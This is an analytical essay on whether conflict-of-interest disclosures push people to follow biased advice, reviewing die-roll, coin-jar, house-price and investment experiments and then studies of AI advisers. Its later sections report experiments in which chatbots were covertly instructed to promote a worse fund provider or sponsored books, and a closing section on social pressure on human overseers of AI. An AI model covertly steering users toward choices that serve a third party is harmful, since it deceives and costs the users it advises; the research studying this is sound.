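In Experiment 5, with 139 pairs, the conflicted adviser either disclosed her stake personally or didn't disclose it. Her reward if the recipient chose B was now a $5 Amazon voucher, emailed later so that she could leave early. Half of the recipients chose after she had left. The others chose in front of her, then saw the prizes again after she left and could change their minds. Everyone knew the procedure in advance.

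Choosing without the adviser present evidently relieved some of the pressure to comply. Among recipients who heard a disclosure and the advice to take B, 88 percent of those who chose in front of the adviser took it, compared with 59 percent of those who chose alone. Those who chose alone also felt less discomfort at refusing (3.18 against 3.88) and less wish to help the adviser (3.50 against 4.21).

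Choosing in private left most of the effect of disclosure in place, though. Among recipients who chose alone, only 15 percent took B without a disclosure, and disclosure raised that share by 44 percentage points. The increase was about as large as the one in public in Experiment 2, where the stakes were higher, and larger than the one in Experiment 1. Trust can't explain it, because recipients in Experiment 5 who heard a disclosure gave the lowest trust ratings in all six experiments, an average of 1.67.

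Sah and colleagues attribute the remaining compliance to lingering pressure. Although recipients chose in private, the adviser would learn their choice within days from whether a voucher arrived. But the recipient was a stranger who would be gone by then, so it is hard to believe that embarrassment alone made so many people accept worse prizes.

The obvious alternative explanation is generosity, since a recipient could send the adviser a $5 voucher by giving up a few dollars in expected winnings. As in Experiment 1, some recipients chose B even though an adviser who disclosed her stake had recommended A. The published percentages imply that 6 of 26 did so at first, compared with none of the 16 who got the same recommendation without a disclosure.

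These numbers are small, but disclosure seems to have made some people want to help. The researchers argue that it did not appear to produce genuine altruism, because people complied less in private. That drop shows that many, though not necessarily all, of the people who complied in public would have preferred not to. There is no reason to expect a remedy that reduces pressure to affect people who comply gladly.

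### Would a cooling-off period help?

When recipients could revise their choice alone, 9 of the 21 who had taken B after a disclosure switched to A, compared with none of the 7 who had taken B without one. A second look at the prizes therefore doesn't seem to have changed minds by itself, although seven people are too few to be sure. The switches reduced compliance from 88 to 50 percent, so letting people revise alone looks like the most promising of the remedies that advisers would know about.

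This is weak evidence about cooling-off periods, in which a buyer has days or weeks to cancel. The recipients reconsidered only minutes later, after the adviser had left. Those who chose alone from the start complied almost as rarely (59 percent), so the adviser's absence may account for most of the change. To test the effect of time, researchers could have everyone decide alone, some immediately and others the next day.

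The experiment also does not establish that a chance to revise removes the effect of disclosure. After the revisions, compliance was 50 percent with disclosure and 28 percent without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .11), but with only 49 people, the results are compatible with disclosure doing anything from slightly reducing compliance to raising it by almost 50 percentage points.

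A right to reconsider might also make people more willing to give in at first, because they can please the adviser now and switch later. There is no clear sign of this, since the initial 88 percent falls between the 84 and 92 percent who complied after personal disclosures in Experiments 3 and 4, where they could not reconsider. The effect would matter more for a real client who gives in, intends to cancel and never does.

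In Sah's experiment, recipients could switch with almost no effort and had nothing to undo. Using a legal cooling-off right usually takes more effort. In *When conflict of interest disclosures backfire*, a podcast from BETA, the Australian government's behavioral economics team, Janine Bialecki said that her mattress came with a 90-day return policy and that the company probably didn't get many back. Sah replied that by then the buyer already has the product, so keeping it is the default and returning it is a hassle.

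She added that the protection weakens if people have to return to the same adviser to change their decision. A client who must phone the adviser to cancel an investment has only postponed the awkward conversation. The experiment is therefore a better model of a rule that requires clients to confirm a purchase from home before it goes through than of one that lets the purchase stand unless they cancel.

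### An easier way to say no

Sah and colleagues also recommend giving people "a convenient and impersonal way" to turn advice down. None of their six experiments tested this, but they cite Church and Kuang (2009), who found that making advice easier to reject somewhat reduced the harm from conflicts of interest. An easier way to refuse should reduce the discomfort without changing how much people expect to lose by complying. For instance, a clinic could ask every patient to return a yes-or-no form to the front desk. The doctor would still learn the answer, as the advisers in Experiment 5 eventually did, so some of the pressure might remain.

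If people learned about conflicts before choosing an adviser, they could avoid having to turn one down in person. In the BETA interview, Sah suggests a public list that grades advisers from A to F or gives them stars. Grades might also change advisers' behavior, and she notes that restaurants in Los Angeles improved after the city introduced hygiene grades. The dot-estimation experiments in *Nothing to Declare* give this some support, since fewer advisers accepted a conflict when the recipient would find out about it. A list is less useful to someone who already has a doctor or lives where there is only one.

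Sah also advises giving people enough time to think about a disclosure. That should help readers who take a sponsorship notice as a sign of expertise, but the die-roll recipients already distrusted the advice they followed.

### Removing the conflict

In Experiment 1, only 7 percent of recipients took lottery B when their adviser earned a prize whatever they chose. None of the remedies brought the share nearly that low. Among all recipients who had a conflicted adviser and heard a disclosure, whatever the adviser recommended, 43 percent took B after the note the adviser didn't know about, 42 percent when they chose alone, and 41 percent after a chance to revise. These figures come from different experiments, but the gap is wide because notes and private decisions help people resist bad advice, whereas almost all of the advisers without a conflict gave good advice.

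Some conflicts of interest are worth having, and others can't be removed. Derwin and colleagues argue that ties between clinicians and companies can be essential for turning early discoveries into treatments. A hospital that banned these ties might lose the people who know most about a new device. Without a ban, it could still prevent a surgeon with such ties from choosing the device for his own patients, or have a colleague with no stake in it review the choice. Rules about money also wouldn't remove biases that don't come from payments, such as a surgeon's preference for surgery.

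Sah and colleagues say they don't oppose transparency and expect disclosure to remain common, so they tested ways to make it less harmful. But they think the best solution is to eliminate conflicts wherever possible. Where that isn't possible, they would at least make unbiased advice easier to get. They also want policymakers to focus less on disclosing conflicts and more on reducing them.

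## Do other experiments find the same effect?

So far, the evidence that people follow bad advice more often after a disclosure comes from the die-roll and ferry experiments, all run by one team, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain. In the best-documented experiments with other designs, recipients never met their advisers and tended to move further from the advice after a disclosure. That is compatible with the social explanation, which predicts little extra compliance when recipients don't face the adviser and the adviser won't learn that they refused.

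### Jars of coins and Pittsburgh houses

Cain and Loewenstein had earlier run two experiments on disclosure with Don Moore, in which recipients estimated a value with an adviser's help. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports the first, which used jars of coins. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports the second, which used houses, as its main study. The figures here come from Cain's doctoral dissertation, which describes both experiments in full.

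In the coin experiment, 147 students either estimated how much money was in each of six jars of coins or advised someone making the estimates. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while recipients saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Recipients earned more for accurate estimates, but advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the recipients' estimates were too high. Some recipients saw a note in large bold type, under the adviser's suggestion, explaining how the adviser was paid.

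The 261 participants in the house experiment had more information to work with. Recipients estimated what four houses near the university had sold for, using a photograph, a map and a description of each. Advisers also knew the tax-assessed values and the prices of comparable houses. Each adviser worked with the same recipient for all four houses, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

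The table covers advisers with a conflict. In each cell, the first figure is without disclosure and the second is with it.

| | Coin jars | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $20.16 → $24.16 | $236,138 → $255,394 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $3.32 → $7.10 | $31,351 → $51,562 |
| Distance between the suggestion and the recipient's estimate | $5.17 → $7.64 | $11,216 → $25,609 |
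| Recipient's estimate | $16.81 → $18.14 | $221,209 → $229,605 |
| Recipient's earnings per round | $1.59 → $1.25 | $1.37 → $0.87 |

Advisers exaggerated significantly more in both experiments when they had to disclose. Recipients in the house experiment discounted the advice more after disclosure, as intended, taking about $26,000 off the suggested price instead of $11,000. But advisers had inflated the price by an extra $20,000, so the bias remaining after the discount rose from about $20,000 to $26,000. If advisers had exaggerated no more than before, the larger discount would have removed most of the bias.

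The coin experiment is harder to interpret because people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. After a disclosure, the average estimate was within two cents of the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual estimates were further off because some recipients discounted the advice far too much and others too little. The fall in recipients' earnings just missed statistical significance (p = .052), while the fall in the house experiment was significant.

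Disclosure therefore cost recipients money in both the coin and house experiments, but it didn't make them more compliant. Their estimates ended up further from the advice, though the difference was significant only in the house experiment (p = .11 for the coins). Recipients also had little reason to feel awkward, because everyone sat in cubicles and used code numbers, and the experimenter carried the advice across the room. In the later rounds, advisers saw their recipients' estimates, so recipients couldn't hide their doubts completely, but they could stay anonymous. Recipients in the house experiment could also take a few thousand dollars off a price without rejecting the advice outright, whereas those in the die-roll experiment had to choose lottery A or lottery B.

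### Do advisers always exaggerate more after disclosing?

Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. The first is strategic exaggeration: advisers who expect recipients to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate. The second is moral licensing: advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned.

In two smaller studies for the 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues tested these explanations separately. Loewenstein and colleagues report that many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected recipients to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was clearer. Participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

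The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, lists one replication of the 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues, which Sah published in 2019. She repeated the house experiment with slight changes for recipients. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed recipients' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. But when she pooled her results with the original ones, recipients earned less with disclosure than without it. Her replication is good evidence for the effect on advisers, although she has worked closely with two of the original researchers.

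The economists Ismayilov and Potters found no such effect in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), which used a different design. An informed adviser had a reason to mislead a less informed decision-maker, and deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers didn't expect disclosure to change decision-makers' reactions much, so they had no strategic motive to exaggerate. Contrary to what moral licensing would predict, they also didn't consider deception more acceptable after a disclosure.

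Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) reports a series of studies in which disclosure could make advice either more or less biased. Disclosure reminded advisers of what they took to be the norm, which was to put clients first in some settings and to look after themselves in others. Someone paid to make a stranger overvalue a jar of coins could easily see the task as a game in which each side looks after itself, but a doctor might not see advising a patient that way.

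Any extra exaggeration also matters for the experiments on compliance, since the die-roll advisers could have argued harder for B after disclosing.

### Investors who could keep their money

Church and Kuang (2009) thought that the coin experiment left out two features of financial markets. Real investors can refuse to invest, and they can sometimes punish a bad adviser. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, they let students playing investors do both.

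Each of the 101 investors started with 100 points, worth $10, and chose how many to put into a risky asset. The investor also had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 100. If the guess was within 10 of the true number, the points invested doubled, and otherwise they halved. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so an honest suggestion was about 38. But she received a bonus equal to 40 percent of the investor's guess, as long as he invested something.

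The two sides sat in separate rooms and never saw each other. An adviser could tell from her pay whether her investor had declined to invest, but not who he was. The social explanation predicts little pressure here, and knowing about the adviser's bonus did make investors more willing to refuse. When they couldn't punish the adviser, 22 percent of those who knew about the bonus invested nothing (5 of 23), compared with none of the 31 who didn't. In the die-roll game, by contrast, learning what the adviser stood to gain made people refuse less often.

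Disclosure alone didn't make advisers exaggerate more. Their suggestions were off by 15 points on average with disclosure and 20 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Church and Kuang think advisers tried to look unbiased because investors could walk away. Their explanation is plausible, but every investor in the experiment could walk away, so the evidence for it is a comparison with the coin experiment, which also differed in other ways.

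Disclosure and punishment worked best together. In some versions, investors could commit in advance to giving up 10 points if they lost money, and an adviser whose suggestion had been off by more than 10 would then lose 25. With both disclosure and this threat, advisers' suggestions were off by only 10 points, and investors averaged 134 points, compared with 93 to 112 in the other groups. Only 15 percent of these investors chose to punish, so the threat seems to have been enough.

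A real client would find it much harder to use such a threat. In the experiment, everyone could agree on what counted as bad advice, and if an investor had asked for a fine, an adviser who gave her bad advice always paid it. Church and Kuang acknowledge that outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell a biased adviser from an unlucky one.

Investors who chose to invest mostly relied on the advice. Their guesses were on average about 3 to 8 points from it, whether or not they knew about the bonus. So people can follow biased advice quite closely even when no one is watching, probably because they have little else to base a number on. The die-roll recipients could see all the prizes, so a lack of other information is a poor explanation for their choices.

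### Experience and second opinions

If recipients discount by the wrong amount, practice might help. In the later rounds of the coin and house experiments, people learned the true values, but this didn't noticeably improve their results. They had only three such rounds with the coins and two with the houses. Loewenstein and colleagues say a 2009 experiment by Koch and Schmidt on experience and reputation suggests that many rounds of feedback can teach recipients how to respond to a disclosure. They doubt this would help most people, who rarely learn how good their adviser's recommendation was.

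Experience of this kind would help recipients judge the advice better, but it wouldn't make refusing it less awkward. The summaries of the experiments by Koch and Schmidt and by Ismayilov and Potters don't mention advisers and recipients meeting, or advisers learning that their advice was refused, so neither result can count as a test of social pressure.

Even expert reviewers may not discount work by conflicted authors when nobody is pressing them to accept it. *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes research on journal peer reviewers. Telling them about authors' conflicts of interest made no difference to their recommendations, or to their ratings of qualities such as a paper's methods and objectivity. This is only an analogy, because a reviewer isn't taking personal advice from the author, but it suggests that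 disclosure can fail simply because people don't use the information.

A second adviser may be more useful than disclosure of the first adviser's conflict. Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2011) notes that laypeople depend on advisers for their most important decisions, although many advisers lack real expertise or have conflicts of interest. In the last study of their 2011 paper, Cain and colleagues gave some people one adviser, who had a conflict, and others two, only one of whom did. People with one adviser took the advice nearly at face value, whether or not the adviser disclosed the conflict. People with two gave the conflicted adviser's advice less weight.

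However, Loewenstein and colleagues say that conditions had to be nearly perfect. Recipients had to know which adviser had a conflict and which didn't, the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased, and both pieces of advice had to arrive at the same time. A patient who gets a second opinion weeks later would not meet the last condition. A second opinion could also let him refuse without giving offense, by saying that another doctor recommended something else, but the study didn't test this.

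### Has anyone else repeated the compliance experiments?

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the die-roll experiments or of the four experiments in *Insinuation Anxiety*. The die-roll effect recurred within the original paper, in different cities and with different prizes. But the same researchers designed all of these experiments, using a similar game and the same wording for the adviser's own disclosure. A second team could test whether the effect depends on the researchers, the game or the wording.

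Reviews of the field don't fill the gap, because members of the original team helped write them. Sah, who was on that team, wrote *The paradox of disclosure*, and another member co-wrote *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker accept that laboratory experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and norms reduced the harm from disclosure in some of them. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

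This is a fair point about medicine, where most bias is probably unintentional. It is also a problem for the die-roll experiments, which told recipients plainly what the adviser wanted them to do. The most realistic test so far, the letters to patients at the Cleveland Clinic, didn't measure whether patients followed their doctors' advice.

### How large could the true effect be?

In the first die-roll experiment, 31 of 41 recipients took lottery B after a disclosure, compared with 22 of 52 without one. The gap is 33.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 52 points.

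To calculate it, we first need the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one such experiment to another:

√(0.756 × 0.244 ÷ 41 + 0.423 × 0.577 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.096

Multiplying 0.096 by 1.96 gives a margin of about 19 points on either side, so the interval runs from roughly 15 to 52 points. Disclosure may therefore have changed the choices of anywhere from about one in seven recipients to about half.

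The table uses the same method for every comparison between disclosure and no disclosure in which recipients chose in front of the adviser. The intervals were calculated for this table, not taken from the papers. The die-roll rows include all recipients who had a conflicted adviser. The counts were calculated from the published percentages, assuming equal group sizes in Experiment 6.

| | Followed her interest, no disclosure | Followed her interest, disclosure | Gap in points (95% interval) |
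|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll Exp. 1 | 22 of 52 | 31 of 41 | 33 (15 to 52) |
| Die-roll Exp. 2 | 9 of 30 | 24 of 32 | 45 (23 to 67) |
| Die-roll Exp. 5, first choice | 7 of 34 | 24 of 34 | 50 (30 to 71) |
| Die-roll Exp. 6 | 18 of 33 | 27 of 33 | 27 (6 to 49) |
| Ferry | 14 of 70 | 26 of 62 | 22 (7 to 37) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the experiments don't show whether the effect is modest or very large. The intervals also account only for chance variation, not for differences between passers-by choosing prizes and patients choosing treatments.

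The method sections for the first five die-roll experiments give no rule for when to stop recruiting, an omission that was common at the time. If researchers check their data at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below .05, they will find an effect about 14 percent of the time when there is no real effect, instead of 5 percent. There is no sign that Sah and colleagues did this, and p-values of .001 or less, as in Experiments 1 and 2, would be hard to reach this way. Results close to the threshold, such as some of those on remedies, deserve more caution.

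### Which recipients should count?

Sah and colleagues often report results only for recipients whose adviser recommended B. This restriction made little difference in Experiment 1, but it matters more in the experiments on remedies.

In Experiment 5, disclosure raised the share of recipients who took B when choosing alone from 12 to 42 percent, or 30 points. Among those who had been advised to take B, the increase was 44 points. The overall increase was smaller partly because fewer advisers recommended B when they had to disclose (58 percent, compared with 79 percent). This difference may be chance, but the advisers who still recommended B after disclosing may have been the more determined or persuasive ones, which would have put their recipients under more pressure than a typical recipient.

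In Experiment 4, the evidence on common knowledge depends on which recipients are counted. Among those advised to take B, significantly more took it when the adviser knew about their note than when she didn't. Among all recipients, 60 percent took B when the adviser knew and 43 percent when she didn't. The interval for this 17-point gap, calculated as before, runs from about −3 to 37, so the gap could be due to chance. Counting only recipients advised to take B is unlikely to have seriously unbalanced the groups, since almost equal shares of advisers recommended B in each, and including people who received good advice will have diluted any effect. Still, the result among those advised to take B is less secure than its p-value of .03 suggests.

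The survey evidence on pressure has a different weakness, since recipients answered after they had chosen and may have been justifying their choice. Answers to the two questions that made up the pressure score in Experiment 1 also weren't very consistent with each other. Their reliability coefficient was .59, and researchers usually look for at least .70.

Asking people about pressure before they choose could make them think about how awkward a refusal would be. To check for this, researchers could ask half of the recipients before they choose and half afterward. If the two groups choose each lottery at similar rates, the question probably didn't influence the choice, and the earlier answers would be a better guide than answers given afterward to whether pressure came before compliance.

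## Do people feel this pressure when the adviser is an AI?

In all of the experiments so far, the adviser was a person, even if only a recorded or imaginary one. But people also take advice from software. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 43 percent said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. If a client knows that a bank profits from the fund its chatbot recommends, he has the same reason to doubt the advice as a client whose human adviser earns a commission, but it is less clear that he would feel awkward refusing it.

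### Who would take offense?

A client can feel insinuation anxiety with a chatbot only if he believes that refusing its advice will suggest to someone that he suspects bias, and if he cares what they think.

He might care about the chatbot itself, as some people do when they thank one for its help. Or he might care about the people behind it, such as a branch manager who can see that he ignored the recommendation. In that case, though, the accusation is less personal because he would be objecting to how the bank set up its software, much like a patient who had read the clinic's sheet. And if he already expects a bank's chatbot to favor the bank, a disclosure hardly changes what his refusal implies, as with the used-car salesman.

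The panhandler effect also depends on a person who gains when the advice is followed. Software doesn't benefit from a commission, and few customers feel they owe their bank a favor. They might feel differently about an employee whose bonus depends on the sale.

### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

Greubel and colleagues ran the closest test so far in April and May 2026. Their final sample was 3,700 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants in the role of investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how many to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units on each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3 percent.

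Provider A is better for someone who invests 66 units or less, and B is better from 67 units up. This holds whatever the index does, because both funds grow at the same rate. Someone who invests 45 units with A has 43 left after the commission and keeps 91 percent of what those grow into, which is equivalent to 39.13 units before growth. The same calculation for B gives 37.83. For someone who invests 100 units, A gives 89.18 and B gives 91.18.

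Most investors got advice before choosing a provider. Some chatted with a neutrally presented AI adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random, but hadn't told the investors. For others, the same chatbot was presented as a service of their bank. Another participant played the bank, making no decisions but receiving £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider.

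These investors read in their instructions that the bank participant would receive "a bonus payment, the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider." The instructions didn't specify how large the bonus was or which provider would earn it.

A third group of investors chatted with another participant, who earned £2.50 for steering them to one provider. In a smaller exploratory group, the adviser reported working as a financial adviser. Investors in both groups read a disclosure like the one about the bank.

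The table shows how many investors chose the provider their adviser promoted. The first row shows how many chose the same provider without any advice.

| | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 64.8% |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 51.2% |
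| Financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 61.6% |

Investors followed the bank's chatbot about as often as the neutral one, although Greubel and colleagues had predicted they would be more skeptical of it. The bank's chatbot also swayed people who could probably have chosen well without it. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7 percent chose the better provider when they had no advice, but 47.9 percent did when the bank's chatbot promoted the other one. Some of them may have relied on a simple rule, such as picking the lower percentage fee, which a plausible argument could easily lead them to abandon.

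### Undiminished influence is not increased compliance

The disclosure made no detectable difference to compliance in the fund experiment. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, compliance was 0.8 points lower with the bank's version, and the published standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 9 points lower to 7 points higher. That rules out an increase close to the 27 to 50 points found in the die-roll experiments.

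The social explanation doesn't predict a large increase here anyway. The disclosure came from the researchers' instructions, not the adviser, and investors never met the person playing the bank. Most also had little time to form a relationship with the chatbot, since investors most often sent just one message.

Several things could explain the lack of change. Investors may not have thought about the bonus once they were comparing fees, or may not have realized that it could bias the chatbot, since nobody told them which choice paid the bank. They may have noticed the conflict of interest but had no better source of help with a problem that over a third of people got wrong on their own. The bank's name could also have reassured them enough to cancel out the warning. The experiment had no version with the bank's chatbot but no disclosure, so it can't separate the effect of the name from the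 effect of the bonus.

Lower trust and greater social pressure could also have offset each other, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain suggested for the recorded doctor. Greubel and colleagues asked investors how confident they were in their choice, how much the advice had influenced them and how satisfied they were with it, but they describe no questions about discomfort at refusing or about whose interests the adviser put first. Satisfaction was about the same with both chatbots (3.76 for the bank's and 3.75 for the neutral one when they promoted the worse provider, on a five-point scale). These scores give no sign of two strong and opposite reactions, though people can be satisfied with advice they don't trust.

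Generosity doesn't seem to have had much effect. With average returns, an investor who chose the worse provider lost at most about 9 pence, so anyone who guessed which choice earned the bank participant a bonus could have helped cheaply. But investors didn't know how small their own loss was or how large the bonus was.

Investors followed lay human advisers significantly less often than the bank's chatbot, by 13.6 points when the advice was bad. Strong social pressure should have had the opposite effect, by making people the hardest to refuse. The most likely reason for the gap is that the chatbot made better arguments. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without being told which advisers were human. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and people 4.73. Adjusting for this score reduced the overall gap between AI and human advisers from 12.2 to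 2.2 points. A language model may give higher ratings to writing like its own, but ratings from another company's model produced similar results.

The comparison with human advisers doesn't show how investors reacted to the disclosure itself, because every investor with a human adviser received it. The chat was also anonymous, which probably made a human adviser much easier to refuse than one met in person.

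### A sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a clearer disclosure. In their two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalog, a fifth of which the researchers had randomly picked to be sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When people first read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label, 55.5 percent did.

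The share was lower with the label and warning, as supporters of disclosure would hope, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply that the label and warning could have lowered the share by as much as 12 points or raised it by about 1, before any correction for multiple comparisons. So this experiment also provides no evidence that disclosure made the chatbot harder to refuse.

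Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. If they had chosen a sponsored book only to avoid turning down the chatbot, more of them should have taken the money. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book in every group, and the differences weren't significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that people hadn't complied superficially. The exchange resembles the die-roll experiment in which recipients could revise their choice after the adviser had left, and many of them did.

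Many people also seem to have made little use of the warning. When Salvi and colleagues asked which products the chatbot had favored, people who had seen the labels scored only 35.1 percent on average, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. A person who doesn't connect the label with the chatbot's advice has no reason to worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation.

### Politeness toward computers

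The idea that people treat machines socially long predates today's chatbots. In experiments in the 1990s, people who had just used a computer rated it more favorably when they gave their ratings on that same computer than when they used a different one. They seemed to be avoiding criticizing the computer directly. This research became known as "Computers Are Social Actors," after the claim that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it.

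The politeness result resembles insinuation anxiety because in both cases people hold back a negative judgment in front of the person or computer being judged. But following bad advice harms the person who follows it, while giving a kind rating doesn't harm the rater. Many people were also unfamiliar with computers in the 1990s, so the result is a poor guide to how people treat a chatbot they use every day.

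More recent work distinguishes two reasons for going along with others. In informational conformity, people think the others are more likely to be right. In normative conformity, they want to avoid the social cost of disagreeing. Insinuation anxiety belongs with the second. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reviews research finding that normative conformity is generally weaker with machines than with people, although robots that look or behave more like humans can increase it.

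In their own experiments with 348 people, Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether human-like presentation does the same for AI advice. Participants read short profiles and made predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Presenting the AIs as more human made their advice seem more useful in some tasks, but on average it didn't increase the pressure to conform. When one AI in a panel disagreed with the rest, the pressure fell. None of the AIs had a stake in the answer, so the experiments can't show how people would feel about implying that one was biased.

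### Discomfort at disagreeing with an algorithm

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) comes closest to measuring this pressure. In four studies, 1,445 online workers classified images, an easy task that they could do perfectly without help. Many still followed AI recommendations that were plainly wrong. An earlier report on three studies, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), found that this happened in 8.8 to 26.5 percent of tasks.

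The 2025 article attributes part of this to normative pressure, which it measured as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. In a mediation analysis, this discomfort partly accounted for people's reliance on the wrong advice. The workers could see the right answer for themselves, so a lack of information is a weak explanation for why they followed the advice.

However, the workers had no reason to suspect the AI of serving anyone's financial interest, so they are very unlikely to have worried about accusing it of bias. Their discomfort may have come from doubting what they saw, or from fear that whoever was paying them would reject answers that contradicted the algorithm. Liel and Zalmanson attribute the pressure to the legitimacy that algorithms have in workplaces and other social structures, which fits worry about the employer better than worry about offending the software.

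That could also explain why workers in the 2023 report conformed more to an algorithm than to identical recommendations from people. In the research on simple visual tasks that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people conformed less to robots and virtual characters than to humans. Workers may take the output of an algorithm supplied by their employer as the official answer, whereas a robot in a visual task is only another participant.

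Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects, as one would expect if people weigh discomfort against the harm of complying. This suggests the pressure matters most in routine decisions that seem to have few consequences.

### Following a rule set by ChatGPT

People may also obey a machine without caring what anyone infers from a refusal. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Following the rule cost participants $1.20. Nobody punished them for breaking it, and breaking it cost nobody else anything.

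The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the others that another Prolific user had. The rule was followed by 64.3 percent of those told it came from ChatGPT and 63.9 percent of those told it came from a person, though the researchers had expected more people to obey the human. With samples of this size, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 6 points in either direction.

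Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale), which makes the equal compliance more surprising. If they had obeyed mainly to spare the rule-setter's feelings, they should have obeyed the person more. Suri and colleagues designed the task so that the remaining reasons to comply were respect for the rule itself and beliefs about what other people do and approve of. Participants in both groups may also have seen the researchers as the real authority, since the researchers put the rule on the screen.

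A rule also differs from advice because an adviser gives people a choice, so they can decline a recommendation without disobeying. The experiment shows that an instruction from an AI can influence people as much as one from a stranger, but not whether disclosing a conflict of interest would increase that influence.

### Less fear of being judged

Other research suggests that people worry less about an AI's opinion of them than about a person's. In *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, Vereckey describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human adviser if the cause was something like unavoidable medical bills, but to an AI if the cause was frivolous spending, even though people generally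 rated human advisers as more competent.

In another experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own. They justified their behavior 33 percent of the time when writing to a human adviser and 15 percent of the time when writing to an AI. The researchers explain that admitting a mistake to a knowledgeable person "means risking their judgment of your character" (quoted in Zaino, *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*).

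The embarrassment in these experiments was about the client's own conduct, whereas a client with insinuation anxiety has done nothing shameful. So someone could feel at ease telling a chatbot about his debts and still feel rude dismissing its advice. But both worries depend on another party thinking badly of him. If clients feel less need to excuse their spending to an AI, they probably also feel less need to excuse refusing its advice.

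People still justified themselves to the AI to some extent, though. The advantage also disappears, So warns, if clients think a human will eventually see what they wrote. The same should apply to refusals. A client who can easily reject a chatbot's fund may hesitate if she expects the bank's adviser to phone the next day and ask why.

### No direct measurement

No published experiment appears to have measured insinuation anxiety toward an AI. To measure it, researchers would have to disclose an interest behind the AI's advice, then ask users whether they worried that refusing the advice would make them seem to suspect bias and, if so, who they thought would get that impression.

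*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, found that participants whose own rankings were further from the AI's thought its advice was less right, yet moved further toward it. This looks similar to the pattern in the die-roll experiments.

But those participants also started further from the AI's ranking, so they could move more towards it. If everyone settled halfway between their own ranking and the AI's, someone who started eight places away would move four, and someone who started two places away would move one. The first person would move further and still disagree more with the AI, even if neither felt any pressure.

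## What do the remedies imply for people who oversee AI systems?

An overseer is anyone who must approve, reject or check what an AI system proposes or does. Overseers might well approve bad work to avoid offending a colleague who spent six months building the system, or others who want it approved. The experiments with AI advisers give little reason to think overseers would do so to avoid offending the system itself.

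The colleague is much more like the adviser in the die-roll game. She gains if the overseer approves the system's work, will find out what he decided, and may take a refusal to mean that he thinks her deadline has affected her judgment. An employer or a client who wants the approval can put him in the same position. The overseer will also have to work with these people again, whereas the advisers and recipients in the experiments were strangers.

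Oversight also differs from the experiments in who bears the loss. Recipients who gave in to the pressure got the worse prizes themselves, but when an overseer gives in, the harm often falls on customers or the public. Under the compliance rule, slight discomfort may be enough to make an overseer give in if others bear most of the loss.

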